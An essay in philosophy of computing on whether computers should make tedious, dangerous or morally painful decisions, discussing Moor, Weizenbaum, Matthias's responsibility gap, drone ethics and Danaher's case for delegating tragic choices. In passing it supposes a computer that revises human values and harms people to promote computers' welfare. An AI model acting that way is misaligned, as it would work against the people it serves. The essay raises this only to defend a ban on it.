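# Should computers make the decisions people do not want to make? Boredom, danger and unpleasant choices

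## What the question is and where it came from

Computer ethics is the branch of philosophy about what people ought to do with computers. One of its early questions was whether some decisions should stay with people however capable computers become. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) answered that very few should. He also claimed, in one sentence of the thirteen-page paper, that some work is so boring or dangerous that it would be morally better to leave its decisions to computers, even if they decide somewhat worse than people do. The claim is unusual because it treats sparing people this work as a reason to use computers, while more familiar arguments for automation appeal to speed, cost or accuracy.

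Besides tedious and dangerous decisions, people also want to avoid choices that will hurt somebody, and having to answer for them afterwards. Moor left open whether the reasoning about tedium and danger applies to these choices too, but his paper contains most of the distinctions needed to ask that question properly.

### What it means for a computer to decide

Moor first had to deal with the objection that computers do not decide anything. He separated two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense it means only arriving at a choice, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense it also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and choosing one on that basis. A sceptic could grant that a computer settles matters as a tossed coin does, but still deny that it finds or weighs options.

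Moor's counterexample was a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula that weighted features of the arrangement of pieces. As it played, sometimes against itself, it adjusted the weights and tried other features, and it eventually beat a human champion. It could not have checked every line of play, which Samuel estimated would take about 10<sup>40</sup> moves. A human player could in principle use the same formula, though far more slowly, so the formula is no evidence that the program fails to decide. Moor also did not think that deciding has to be conscious, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else.

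One version of the objection remained, that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Ability is a skill, while power comes from being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make a United States president's decisions, but an election gives only one person at a time the power to make them. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can also give a computer this kind of power, and Moor wanted them to see that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

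He thought we should find out by testing whether a given computer has the ability, and the right test depends on the decision. Some decisions have clear standards. A bet on a horse wins or loses, and after enough bets the record shows how good the bettor is, so few people care whether he can explain his choices. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were correct, so anyone judging the grading has to look at the reasons for individual marks. Most decisions fall somewhere between these two kinds.

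Computers could sometimes meet the fuzzier test too. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. MYCIN used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and it could show a physician how it had used them to reach its advice. Experts disagree about some treatments, so the program's answers could not all be scored as right or wrong. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

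### Weizenbaum's prohibition and Moor's reply

Moor most wanted to challenge the view of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had become a critic of his own field. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to Weizenbaum's 1976 book of that name, describes the book's central distinction between deciding and choosing. For Weizenbaum, deciding is a kind of computation that someone can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgment, which includes emotion and other things that can't be calculated.

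In the passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even get some of them right, but he says "they ought not be given such tasks". He argues that whatever intelligence a computer has must be alien to human concerns, so it will reach its decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought it obscene even to ask what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer.

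Moor answered that an outsider may lack information without lacking competence. A visiting physician can understand a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer that never gets infections may still be very good at treating them. He also found the word "bases" unclear. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. Judging and psychiatry have fuzzy standards, so competence in them should be assessed by the quality of the reasons given. Moor argued that nobody could rule out in advance that a computer would one day support its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice, though he did not predict that this would happen.

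This answers the claim about bases well, but the "ought not" less well. Weizenbaum had already allowed that a computer might reach correct verdicts, so further proof of competence was unlikely to persuade him. Lawyers now have a similar dispute over whether there is a right to a human decision. According to *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026), one side argues that AI's opacity prevents it from giving the kind of explanation a decision requires, and the other replies that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

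Moor's own argument gives some support to the point about explanation, since he treated reasons as the main evidence of competence wherever standards are fuzzy. MYCIN could show the rules it used, but a neural network has no such rules to show. Andreas Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a network holds no list of what it has learned, so people can only infer its knowledge from how it behaves in tests. Moor allowed that good enough performance could be sufficient evidence even if nobody could see how the system worked inside. But it is hard to say what would count as good enough performance in a judge's decisions if the reasons were missing.

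### Three maxims and one prohibition

Even if computers became good at a wide range of important decisions, people might still have grounds to forbid them to make some. Moor considered three rules that would do this, which he called "dubious maxims". He rejected all three as general rules but granted that each points to something important.

One proposal would reserve for people every decision they want to make. It appeals because people enjoy making decisions and value the freedom to make them. A computer could competently tell a man which shoe to put on first each morning, but his life would be worse for it. Other goods can outweigh this enjoyment, however. If a computer chose medical treatments far better than the people who want to keep choosing them, the lives saved and suffering avoided would be a powerful moral reason to let the computer choose.

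Another proposed rule would forbid computers to make any decision that people cannot override. Moor asked his readers to imagine that computers drive the cars, that deaths and injuries fall substantially as a result, and that accidents rise sharply whenever a person takes over the driving. In that case, he argued, people should remove the override on both moral and prudential grounds.

Moor considered a maxim that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. He agreed that nobody wants the less competent party making life-or-death medical decisions, but he rejected the maxim because it doesn't account for how the work affects the people who do it. Some work is "boring, time-consuming, or dangerous", he argued, and sparing people that work may matter more morally than a modest loss of competence when computers take it over. His examples were certain kinds of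 factory work and prolonged space travel.

In both examples, Moor wants to spare people the experience of being there, whether for hours on an assembly line or months in a capsule. The machine takes over the decisions because they come with the job, and neither job involves a painful moral choice about whose interests to sacrifice. Moor wrote only that such work "may be" bad enough to justify sacrificing "some" competence. He didn't say how much worse the machine's decisions could be before the relief stopped being worth it, and that question needs a separate argument.

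Moor's reason for leaving a decision with people is that they enjoy making it and value the freedom to do so. People get little enjoyment from an unwanted decision, and they may gladly give up the freedom to make it. On Moor's account, then, unwanted decisions seem the easiest to hand over to computers. Weizenbaum would have disagreed, since his case for human judges never depended on whether they enjoy the work.

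Moor did accept one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or how to rank them. People judge everything else by these goals and values, including whether a computer is doing any good, and they want computers to work for human ends. A computer free to revise them might harm people to promote the welfare of computers. He thought very little would be lost by the ban, because people rarely change their basic values anyway.

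The philosopher Deborah Johnson, with John Snapper, reprinted Moor's paper in a 1985 anthology. According to the blog post *Computer Ethics 1985*, it came last in a group of essays mostly about liability. Forty years later, in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) disagreed with Moor's conclusion. She argues that computers can't be kept away from the choice of values, because of the nature of values and the way they are "intertwined" in computer decision making.

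A lung-cancer program that Matthias discusses is an example of such intertwining. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care to avoid false alarms, which can cost healthy patients money and cause them great distress. They ranked one harm above another, and the program applies that ranking to every slide it examines. Moor could answer that the program only carries out the designers' ranking, which his rule permits. That answer holds as long as somebody set the priority knowingly. But Moor's ban covers priorities among values as well as the values themselves, and such priorities come up in ordinary decisions. Johnson seems right that the ban affects more of everyday computing than Moor supposed.

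### Dull, dangerous and painful decisions

The question covers three reasons for not wanting to make a decision. The decision may be dull, like passing or rejecting identical parts on a production line for eight hours. It may require someone to be in a dangerous place. Or it may be morally painful, like choosing which employees to dismiss. These reasons can overlap. A soldier under fire who has to decide whether to shoot faces both danger and moral pain.

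The trouble with dull and dangerous decisions lies mostly in the circumstances, which people can sometimes change while still making the decisions themselves. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from a desk on Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so she may steer badly, but she is safe and still the one steering. A manager with a list of names cannot solve her problem this way, because she dreads the choice itself and the guilt, regret and blame that may follow. Together, these make up what one can call the burden of choice.

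Painful decisions like these are usually morally loaded, meaning that they help some people and harm or pass over others, and whoever makes them may have to answer for it. A few are tragic choices, in which moral claims conflict and something is lost whatever is decided. Moor's one prohibition makes it awkward to extend his argument to these choices. If a choice is painful because two basic values conflict, a machine that settles it may be doing what he said no machine should do, unless people have already decided which value comes first.

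The closest Moor came to such a case was an example about a layoff. A company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% cut in staff, but the computer has only picked out the 20% with the least seniority. Moor used the example to warn against exaggerating computers' competence, but it also shows people using a computer to avoid responsibility for a decision it did not really make.

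### Delegation and responsibility

Delegation means giving another person or a machine the power to make a decision that was one's own. A physician who reads MYCIN's advice and then prescribes is consulting the program, while a hospital that dispenses whatever drug it names has delegated the decision. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since a physician who signs every recommendation unread formally keeps the power to decide but exercises little of it.

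The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to something, while backward-looking responsibility means being answerable or blameworthy for what has happened. A lifeguard on her shift has forward-looking responsibility for the swimmers. If one drowns while she is reading a magazine, she is also responsible in the backward-looking sense. If she was watching carefully and could not have reached him in time, she had the same duty but is not to blame.

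Most philosophers attach at least three conditions to blame: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Computers can make it hard to tell who meets these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person. Still, many of those involved could have acted differently, and they shared the fault.

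A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes an outcome and nobody can fairly hold either the machine or any person responsible for it. Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, described the problem in 2004 in what a colleague quoted by The Irish Times (2023) called "an obscure article in an obscure journal", and philosophers have argued over it since. His argument starts with who controls a product. Ordinarily, the maker specifies how it behaves, and a user who follows the specification takes control of it and answers for the results. A man who burns his house down with a normal candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case.

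Matthias's example is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted this failure. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are bound to occur even when everyone has built and run it properly. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. In a footnote, he conceded that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because people still control whether a learning machine is sold or installed,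 even if they cannot control what it does later.

Moor had stressed that kind of decision. Computers may cause outcomes, he wrote, but they are not legally or morally responsible for them: "One cannot sue a computer." People therefore have a continuing duty to ask what a computer is competent to do, what evidence there is of that competence, and why, given human values, it is better to use the computer than a person. He worried that economic pressure would stop them asking, and that the result could be dehumanising, whether computers made decisions that belong to people or people made decisions they should have left to computers.

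Moor's position is compatible with Matthias's, because Moor's duty applies before a decision is handed over and Matthias's gap concerns blame afterwards. An owner who tested the elevator thoroughly has done her duty and may be blameless when it strands someone. When people hand over dull work, such a gap is an unintended side effect. But a manager who lets a program choose whom to dismiss because she dreads answering for the choice wants something very like that gap, and by Moor's standard she cannot have it. She had full control over whether to hand over the list, and she still owes the people on it an explanation of what the program could do and why she thought it should choose instead of her.

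## The argument for sparing people dull and dangerous work

Moor stated his claim about boring and dangerous work without arguing for it at length. Written out in full, his reasoning needs six steps:

1. Some jobs consist largely of decisions that are boring, time-consuming or dangerous to make.
2. Enduring such work is bad for the people who do it, and this counts morally.
3. A computer can make the same decisions without enduring anything.
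4. The computer may decide somewhat worse than a person, and its extra mistakes will do some harm.
5. If sparing people the work does more good than the extra mistakes do harm, it is morally better to use the computer.
6. In some jobs, such as certain kinds of factory work and prolonged space travel, it does more good.

It follows that in those jobs people should let the less competent computer decide.

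The third step depends on what kind of computer does the work. Moor limited his paper to computers that are not persons, partly to avoid questions about civil rights. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's later argument against autonomous weapons, which Simpson and Müller (2015) summarise in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, shows why this limit matters. Sparrow argued that a robot complex enough to suffer would probably be a moral agent too, and that sending it to war in a soldier's place would then bring no moral gain.

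The fifth step comes from Moor's view that people should treat computer decision making as an instrument, and ask in each situation whether it serves their values better than the alternative. One can turn this into a rule. Delegate the decision when:

(machine error rate − human error rate) × harm per error < burden spared per decision

The left side is the expected extra harm per decision if the machine decides, and the right side is what the worker no longer has to put up with.

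Invented numbers can illustrate the rule. Suppose an inspector on a production line gets 2% of parts wrong and a machine gets 3% wrong. Each mistake does 5 units of harm, and each decision causes the inspector 0.1 units of tedium. The machine then adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 units of harm per decision, half the tedium it removes, so under the rule the machine should make the decisions. If the parts go into brakes and a mistake does 50 units of harm, the machine adds 0.5 units of harm per decision, five times the tedium it removes, and the inspector should stay.

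The rule also shows how much worse the machine may be, a question Moor left open. The largest acceptable gap in error rates is the burden divided by the harm per error. With a harm of 5 units, the machine could err up to 4% of the time before the relief stopped being worth it, but with a harm of 50, it could err only 2.2% of the time. A noticeably worse machine is therefore acceptable only if the work is very unpleasant or the mistakes are fairly trivial.

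Real cases are harder to calculate because someone has to measure tedium and injury on the same scale, and there is no obvious way to do that. A single error rate may also be too crude, because passing a faulty brake is far worse than throwing away a good one. As with the lung-cancer program that Matthias discussed, each kind of mistake needs its own rate and its own estimate of harm.

### Who is spared and who pays

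The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, regardless of who gets them. In the factory, the inspector escapes the tedium, but drivers he has never met get the extra faulty brakes.

Simpson and Müller discuss an example that the philosopher James Lenman devised to show what can be wrong with this. In it, 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them will probably die. One policy halves everybody's risk, and 20 die. Another policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the rest. Lenman concluded that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions to protect each person who faces it, and must be able to justify the risk by reasons which that person has.

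Simpson and Müller turned this into a test for autonomous weapons. Civilians on the other side must face a lower risk of wrongful death from a force that includes robots than from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. Only the army that owns the robots gets its people out of danger completely, but Simpson and Müller see no unfairness in this if both conditions are met, because the civilians are safer too.

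In the brake factory, the same test would forbid the trade that Moor wanted to allow, because a less competent machine raises the risk to drivers while the relief goes to somebody else. This seems too strict as a rule for all work. Enemy civilians have no other stake in the robots, but drivers may get cheaper cars, just as travellers benefit from a bridge that an extraordinary flood could bring down. The human error rate is also not a neutral starting point. If inspectors get down to 2% only by spending eight miserable hours a day at the line, some of their customers' safety comes from that misery, and it isn't obvious that customers are entitled to all of that safety. Moor's trade looks fair when the mistakes are scratches in the paint, or when the people who suffer from them also share in the gains, but unfair when strangers have to risk their lives to relieve somebody else's boredom.

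Space travel is an easier case because most of the risk on a crewed spacecraft falls on the crew. If they stay at home, a mistake by the onboard computer can destroy the craft without killing anybody. Replacing them reduces both the burden on people and the harm from each error, so the computer can be a good deal worse than a crew and still be the better choice.

People who estimate harm can underestimate it. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that the US military's accidental killings of civilians often reflect a relative disregard for their safety, and they want assessments of "acceptable risk" to treat all non-combatants as moral equals. A manufacturer that counted only the cost of refunds would make a similar mistake.

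The rule also compares the machine with the job as it is now, even though there may be other ways to make the job bearable. Suppose inspectors who swap tasks every hour find each decision less than half as tedious, so the burden falls from 0.1 to 0.04 units. The machine's extra harm of 0.05 units is now greater than the burden it would spare, and people should keep the work. Redesigning the line might have the same effect. Better pay wouldn't reduce the tedium, but it may be enough if workers accept the bargain freely. And a worker who would rather be bored than unemployed gains nothing when a machine takes his job. The burden spared should therefore be the worker's net gain beyond what rotation, redesign or pay could provide. This makes Moor's argument narrower than it first appears, and strongest for work that nobody can make tolerable.

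### Danger and the principle of unnecessary risk

Danger is harder to relieve than boredom, because higher pay and shorter shifts leave the remaining hours as dangerous as before. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted drones to protect their own people. He derived this duty from the principle of unnecessary risk, which *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) quotes. Under this principle, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The chosen means must also be just and must not make the world worse.

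Strawser's principle is more cautious than Moor's. *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection* (Galliott, 2012) describes the duty to use drones as holding only if an army loses no capability by using them. The principle rules out pointless risks, but it doesn't support giving up some competence for safety.

Danger by itself is a reason to move the person who decides to a safer place. A drone pilot thousands of miles away still chooses when to fire, and a technician on Earth can steer a vehicle on Mars. Danger is a reason to let a machine decide only when nobody can decide well from a distance, for instance because signals take too long or an enemy can jam them.

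Some critics object that it is wrong to kill without running any risk. The legal scholar Paul Kahn, whom Simpson and Müller quote, held that combatants may injure each other only while both sides are at risk. Strawser answered that drones continue a long history of moving soldiers farther from their enemies, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) leans towards his view. Olsthoorn also points out that war is not a sport in which the sides should be evenly matched. Fairness between soldiers seems a weak reason to order anyone to risk death. Galliott's objection is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether there should be a war at all. He argues that if one side's advantage becomes large enough, the justification for war may disappear and leave only some kind of policing.

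Other critics worry about civilians. The political theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must take care not to kill civilians, even at greater risk to themselves. Martin Shaw's *The New Western Way of War* described Western armies instead protecting their own troops by methods that endanger local people. About 500 civilians died in the 1999 Kosovo war, while NATO had no deaths. The military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that bombing from lower altitudes would have been more precise but riskier for the aircrews.

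Olsthoorn replies that drones may remove the need to choose between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians. Because nobody is on board, drones can fly lower and slower and send back detailed images, which should help their operators tell civilians from fighters. Sending a crewed aircraft would show little beyond the pilot's courage if it put both the pilot and civilians in more danger.

This reply depends on the strike happening either way. Van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, argues that drones let politicians use force when the threat does not justify it, because the other side suffers most of the harm. Strawser himself, quoted in the blog post *The Morality of Killing* (2012), conceded that drones could make it easier for a state to go to war.

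The US campaign in Pakistan shows how more frequent drone strikes could cancel out the benefit of better aim. Van der Linden, citing the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that the Bush administration made 51 strikes from 2004 to 2008, and that by the minimum estimates about 40% of the dead were civilians. The Obama administration made 128 strikes in 2010 alone. The civilian share had fallen to about 11%, but the strikes still killed at least 89 civilians that year. These figures do not establish how many strikes there would have been without drones. But Olsthoorn accepts that armies use drones in places where they would never send a pilot, and in those places the right comparison is with no strike at all.

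Strawser's principle does not justify such strikes, since it applies only to good goals. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) similarly argues that the duty to keep soldiers out of danger is less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective. The weighing rule is not limited to good goals, and it counts harm only per decision. That matters little in a factory, where the machine will probably check as many parts as the inspector did. But if the burden kept people from making a decision often, removing it will lead to more decisions, and the total harm can rise even while the error rate falls.

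### When the machine is also the better decider

Moor's argument is needed only when the machine decides worse than a person. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, the left side of the rule is negative, and the rule favors the machine even if the work is no burden. A machine that erred 1% of the time, against the inspector's 2%, would prevent 0.05 units of harm per decision on ordinary parts and 0.5 units on brakes. Drivers would also be safer, so they could not complain that they were put at greater risk to spare the inspector. Anyone who still wanted a person in the job would have to explain why that was worth the additional mistakes.

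Whether machines are already better depends heavily on the kind of decision. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements of AI models' abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving at designing evaluations, where METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" a year after rating models "clearly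 below the bar".

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on the results.

None of this gives the error rate that the rule requires. Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's main measure is the time people need for software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. An inspector who was right half the time would be useless. Performance in real workplaces also falls short of the benchmarks. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares the two at an 80% success rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and reports that estimates based on METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google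 found.

Dull work may suit machines better than these comparisons suggest. Checking parts means making thousands of short decisions under clear standards, and an employer can count a machine's mistakes within days. In much of this work, people may never have to accept the loss of competence that Moor described. But skill at programming does not prove this, so for each task someone still has to answer Moor's question of how anyone has demonstrated that the computer is competent at it.

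### From dull and dangerous decisions to morally loaded ones

Most decisions that people avoid for moral reasons lack clear standards. A manager who has to dismiss 20 of her 100 employees, for example, might gladly leave the choice to a program. To use the weighing rule, she needs the program's error rate and her own. She can count mistakes of fact, such as a wrong starting date. But people disagree about whether a firm should keep its best performers, its longest-serving staff or those with children to support, so nobody can say what percentage of her list is wrong. The harm per error is no easier to measure, because every dismissal hurts somebody even if she chooses well.

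Experts could instead judge the reasons for each choice, as they judged MYCIN's recommendations and as METR's staff judged the evaluations that AI models designed. The resulting acceptance rate would depend on who the experts are. Two panels with different ideas of fairness might rank the manager and the program in opposite orders.

Moor's argument is for accepting a somewhat worse decider in return for relief, so it requires some idea of how much worse the program is. A defender of delegation could reply that nobody needs an exact figure, since if panels with very different views all preferred the program's reasons, it would be odd to insist that the manager was just as competent. That is true, but the program would then be the better decider, and the manager wouldn't need Moor's argument to justify using it.

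The inspector's boredom is also a different kind of burden from the manager's distress. He learns nothing about the parts from being bored, and nobody would think less of him if the boredom vanished. The manager's distress is a response to what she is doing to people, and if she felt none, she would seem to have missed something. Her distress may also affect how she chooses. Therapy sessions with Vietnam veterans led the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, whom Olsthoorn quotes, to think that soldiers who kill from far away get very little of the feedback that would let them see their victims as human. A manager who never reads the list may have the same problem.

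A person who has to make fifty such decisions a week may suffer far more than they warrant, and that excess is still worth preventing, just as boredom is. But the rule treats all of the distress as a reason to delegate, including the part that fits the situation. It also counts the manager's fear of blame, although sparing her the blame may leave nobody answerable to the employees. Under the rule, a more painful choice makes a stronger case for delegation, even when the pain is a good reason to think harder about the people involved.

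Who decides may also matter, whatever the results. Simpson and Müller consider a version of this objection based on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever someone intentionally does to another person must respect that person as a subject. Sparrow applied this view to the technology of killing, which would rule out autonomous weapons if they cannot show such respect. Simpson and Müller answer that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout terminals and then got used to them, and few people now think artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Simpson and Müller expect attitudes to robots to change in the same way.

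They may be right about how attitudes will change, but people can get used to treatment they have good reason to resent. The comparison with shopping is also weak. A customer at a self-checkout misses a short conversation with a cashier, but an employee dismissed by a program loses her job, and she may reasonably want to know that somebody thought about her beforehand.

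## The argument for handing over tragic choices

Distress over a choice can be appropriate and still be more than anyone should have to bear. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) argues that machines could relieve people of some of these choices, and that society should sometimes accept the responsibility gap that results. He knew his view was unusual, since most people who write about these gaps want to close them or show that they don't exist.

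He starts by claiming that many moral choices are tragic. People cope by denying this, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. If they pass it to another person, that person may suffer instead. A machine doesn't suffer, so delegating to one causes less suffering. But this benefit disappears if people look for someone to blame, so they have to accept the gap in responsibility.

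### Choices that leave something owed

Danaher defines a tragic choice as an irreconcilable conflict between obligations or values, in which whoever decides must sacrifice one of them. Such a choice leaves a moral remainder, the regret or unmet obligation that persists even if the choice was justified. He takes these ideas from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. Tessman distinguishes dilemmas, in which neither obligation outweighs the other, from ordinary moral conflicts, in which one obligation can cancel the other, as when someone misses a lunch appointment to help at a car crash.

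Danaher gives the example of a physician who can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. This could happen if both needed a ventilator and the hospital had only one left. Many physicians faced this kind of choice early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some philosophers deny that she faces a dilemma. One argument starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can". She can't save both patients, so she has no duty to save both and breaks no duty by saving only one. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, argue instead that she can settle the conflict by comparing outcomes. They might count quality-adjusted life years, which give a year of poor health less weight than a year of good health. If the ventilator would give the younger patient 25 such years and the older one 6, she ought to save the younger, and that duty overrides the other.

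Williams and Tessman thought that this did not match people's experience of such choices. Williams held that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. In Danaher's illustration, a man who believes he got married on a Friday gives up that belief entirely when he discovers it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at New York University, and he goes to Aruba, he may still wish he had gone to New York. Likewise, the physician who saves one patient goes on feeling that she owed something to the other.

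A consequentialist can explain that feeling without supposing that she left a duty unmet. Physicians who felt nothing after such a death might take less care with the next patient, so their regret is useful even when they have done nothing wrong. Tessman gives two more reasons to believe in moral remainders. The first is that there are many values, such as freedom, equality and security, and no common scale for measuring them, so when two clash, a gain in one does not make up for a loss in the other. The second is that each person is unique and equally valuable, so a duty to one person cannot be exchanged for a duty to another.

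The point about persons is more convincing. People often rank unlike values in a particular case, as a council does when it closes a swimming pool to keep an ambulance station open. But ranking two patients does not make the survival of one a benefit to the other, who dies. Still, a defender of "ought implies can" could agree that the death is a terrible loss but deny that the physician wronged anyone.

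Danaher doesn't try to settle this dispute. He says it may be enough that choices seem tragic, or that people are unsure, because they will then keep wondering whether they chose rightly. This shows that choosing can be a burden, but it doesn't establish his later claim that it is often unfair to expect anyone to take responsibility for the outcome. A choice that only seems tragic may have a right answer, and a person who missed it through carelessness could have done better.

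Danaher also uses the word "tragic" broadly. He applies it to most decisions about public spending, and to giving to a deworming charity when a local homelessness charity also needs the money. Other scholars prefer a narrow definition, and Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes a dispute about how narrow it should be. Under a broader definition, Danaher's argument would allow people to hand over more decisions.

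### One ventilator and three ways of coping

The physician could deny that there was any conflict, which Danaher calls illusionism. She might tell herself that the older patient would have died anyway, or that the hospital's protocol left her no choice. This lets her sleep and keep treating other patients when brooding might paralyse her. But it rewards ignorance, and the illusion may not last if she keeps facing the same choice. Danaher also counts the philosophical arguments against dilemmas as a sophisticated form of illusionism. That is unfair, since a physician who accepts a sound argument is not deluding herself.

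She could instead delegate the choice, perhaps to a triage committee that has never met either patient. The committee may know more and be more impartial. Delegation can also settle disputes, as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued about legal authority. Danaher gives the example of two farmers who agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. An arbitrator does the moral reasoning for them, since just telling them to be fair would not help.

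The drawback is that the committee now has the burden and may face the same choice every day. Danaher compares its members to the content moderators who review disturbing posts for Facebook. He also worries that people who delegate too readily will lose the ability to make moral choices themselves.

Finally, the physician could decide, tell both families, and accept responsibility for the choice. Danaher calls this responsibilisation. It is honest, it exercises her moral judgment, and many people would admire her. But she may feel guilty for years, and people who would have chosen the other patient may condemn her even though she had no good option. Syndicate's introduction links the dilemmas of the pandemic to moral distress and burnout among healthcare workers.

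Danaher thinks each approach is sometimes the best one available. People can also combine them, for instance when a physician decides as part of a team whose members share responsibility for the decision. No member carries the burden alone, so it is fairer to compare the machine with such a team than with a physician who decides alone.

### What changes when a machine decides

Suppose the hospital has a program that reads both patients' records and assigns the ventilator. The physician doesn't have to choose, and no committee member lies awake worrying about the decision. Danaher's central claim is that this gives people the benefits of delegation without its usual psychological burden.

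The claim depends on how people react afterwards. If the older patient's family blames the physician for following the program, or she blames herself for switching it on, she bears the burden again. Danaher therefore thinks people must give up some forward-looking responsibility, by no longer seeing the choice as theirs to make. He argues that it makes little sense to blame them for the result if the choice was not their duty.

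*AI and the responsibility gap* (2023), a reader's letter in The Irish Times, gives an older, low-tech example of a responsibility gap that it says had a positive effect. Members of a firing squad could ease their guilt by thinking that they might not have fired the fatal shot. But this relieves only the people who shoot. Whoever ordered the execution still has to answer for it, and a squad that feels less guilt may be readier to carry out the next one.

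Danaher sets conditions on delegation. The choice must be tragic, and people must be confident that the machine is reliable and that it deals with the moral trade-offs. They must also keep enough choices for themselves to stay in practice. Somebody has to check that these conditions are met before the hospital uses the program, and keep checking afterwards. The conditions therefore leave people with a good deal of forward-looking responsibility. Even if the physician no longer has a duty to choose between the patients, the hospital has a duty to know how the program chooses.

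The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who had argued for closing accountability gaps, reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022. She thought similar arguments could apply to drone operators and to people who review police body-camera footage. She still expected to argue for closing gaps, though with more nuance. Her examples mix two burdens. The physician suffers because of what she has to decide, while someone who watches violent footage all day suffers mainly from what he sees. Sparing him that is close to Moor's case for sparing people dangerous work.

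Danaher treats the physician's suffering as a harm to reduce. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, holds that people facing grave decisions deserve someone who feels the weight of those decisions. If she is right, the machine's lack of distress is a defect as well as an advantage.

Danaher also assumes that machines feel no distress, an assumption he calls safe "at least given present-day technology". He accepts, as Sparrow did with robot soldiers, that the argument fails for a machine that can suffer. Some AI companies have since become less certain. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, partly because one had shown a pattern of apparent distress in tests. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, and it still treated the question as open in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. But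 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in August 2025 that there was no evidence that AI systems were conscious.

A model that learned from human writing would probably produce distressed language whether or not it felt anything, so its apparent distress is weak evidence of suffering. A hospital could also assign ventilators with a simple scoring program instead of a chatbot, and nobody has given a serious reason to think such a program suffers. Danaher's assumption is therefore still reasonable for many of the systems he had in mind, though less secure for models that discuss the patients in words.

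### Would a lottery do?

Sparing people a terrible choice may not require an intelligent machine. Danaher takes this objection from the legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, who defend lotteries for cases where the claims on each side seem equally strong and time or resources are short. For example, if three sailors are on a life raft that will sink unless one goes overboard, drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth most.

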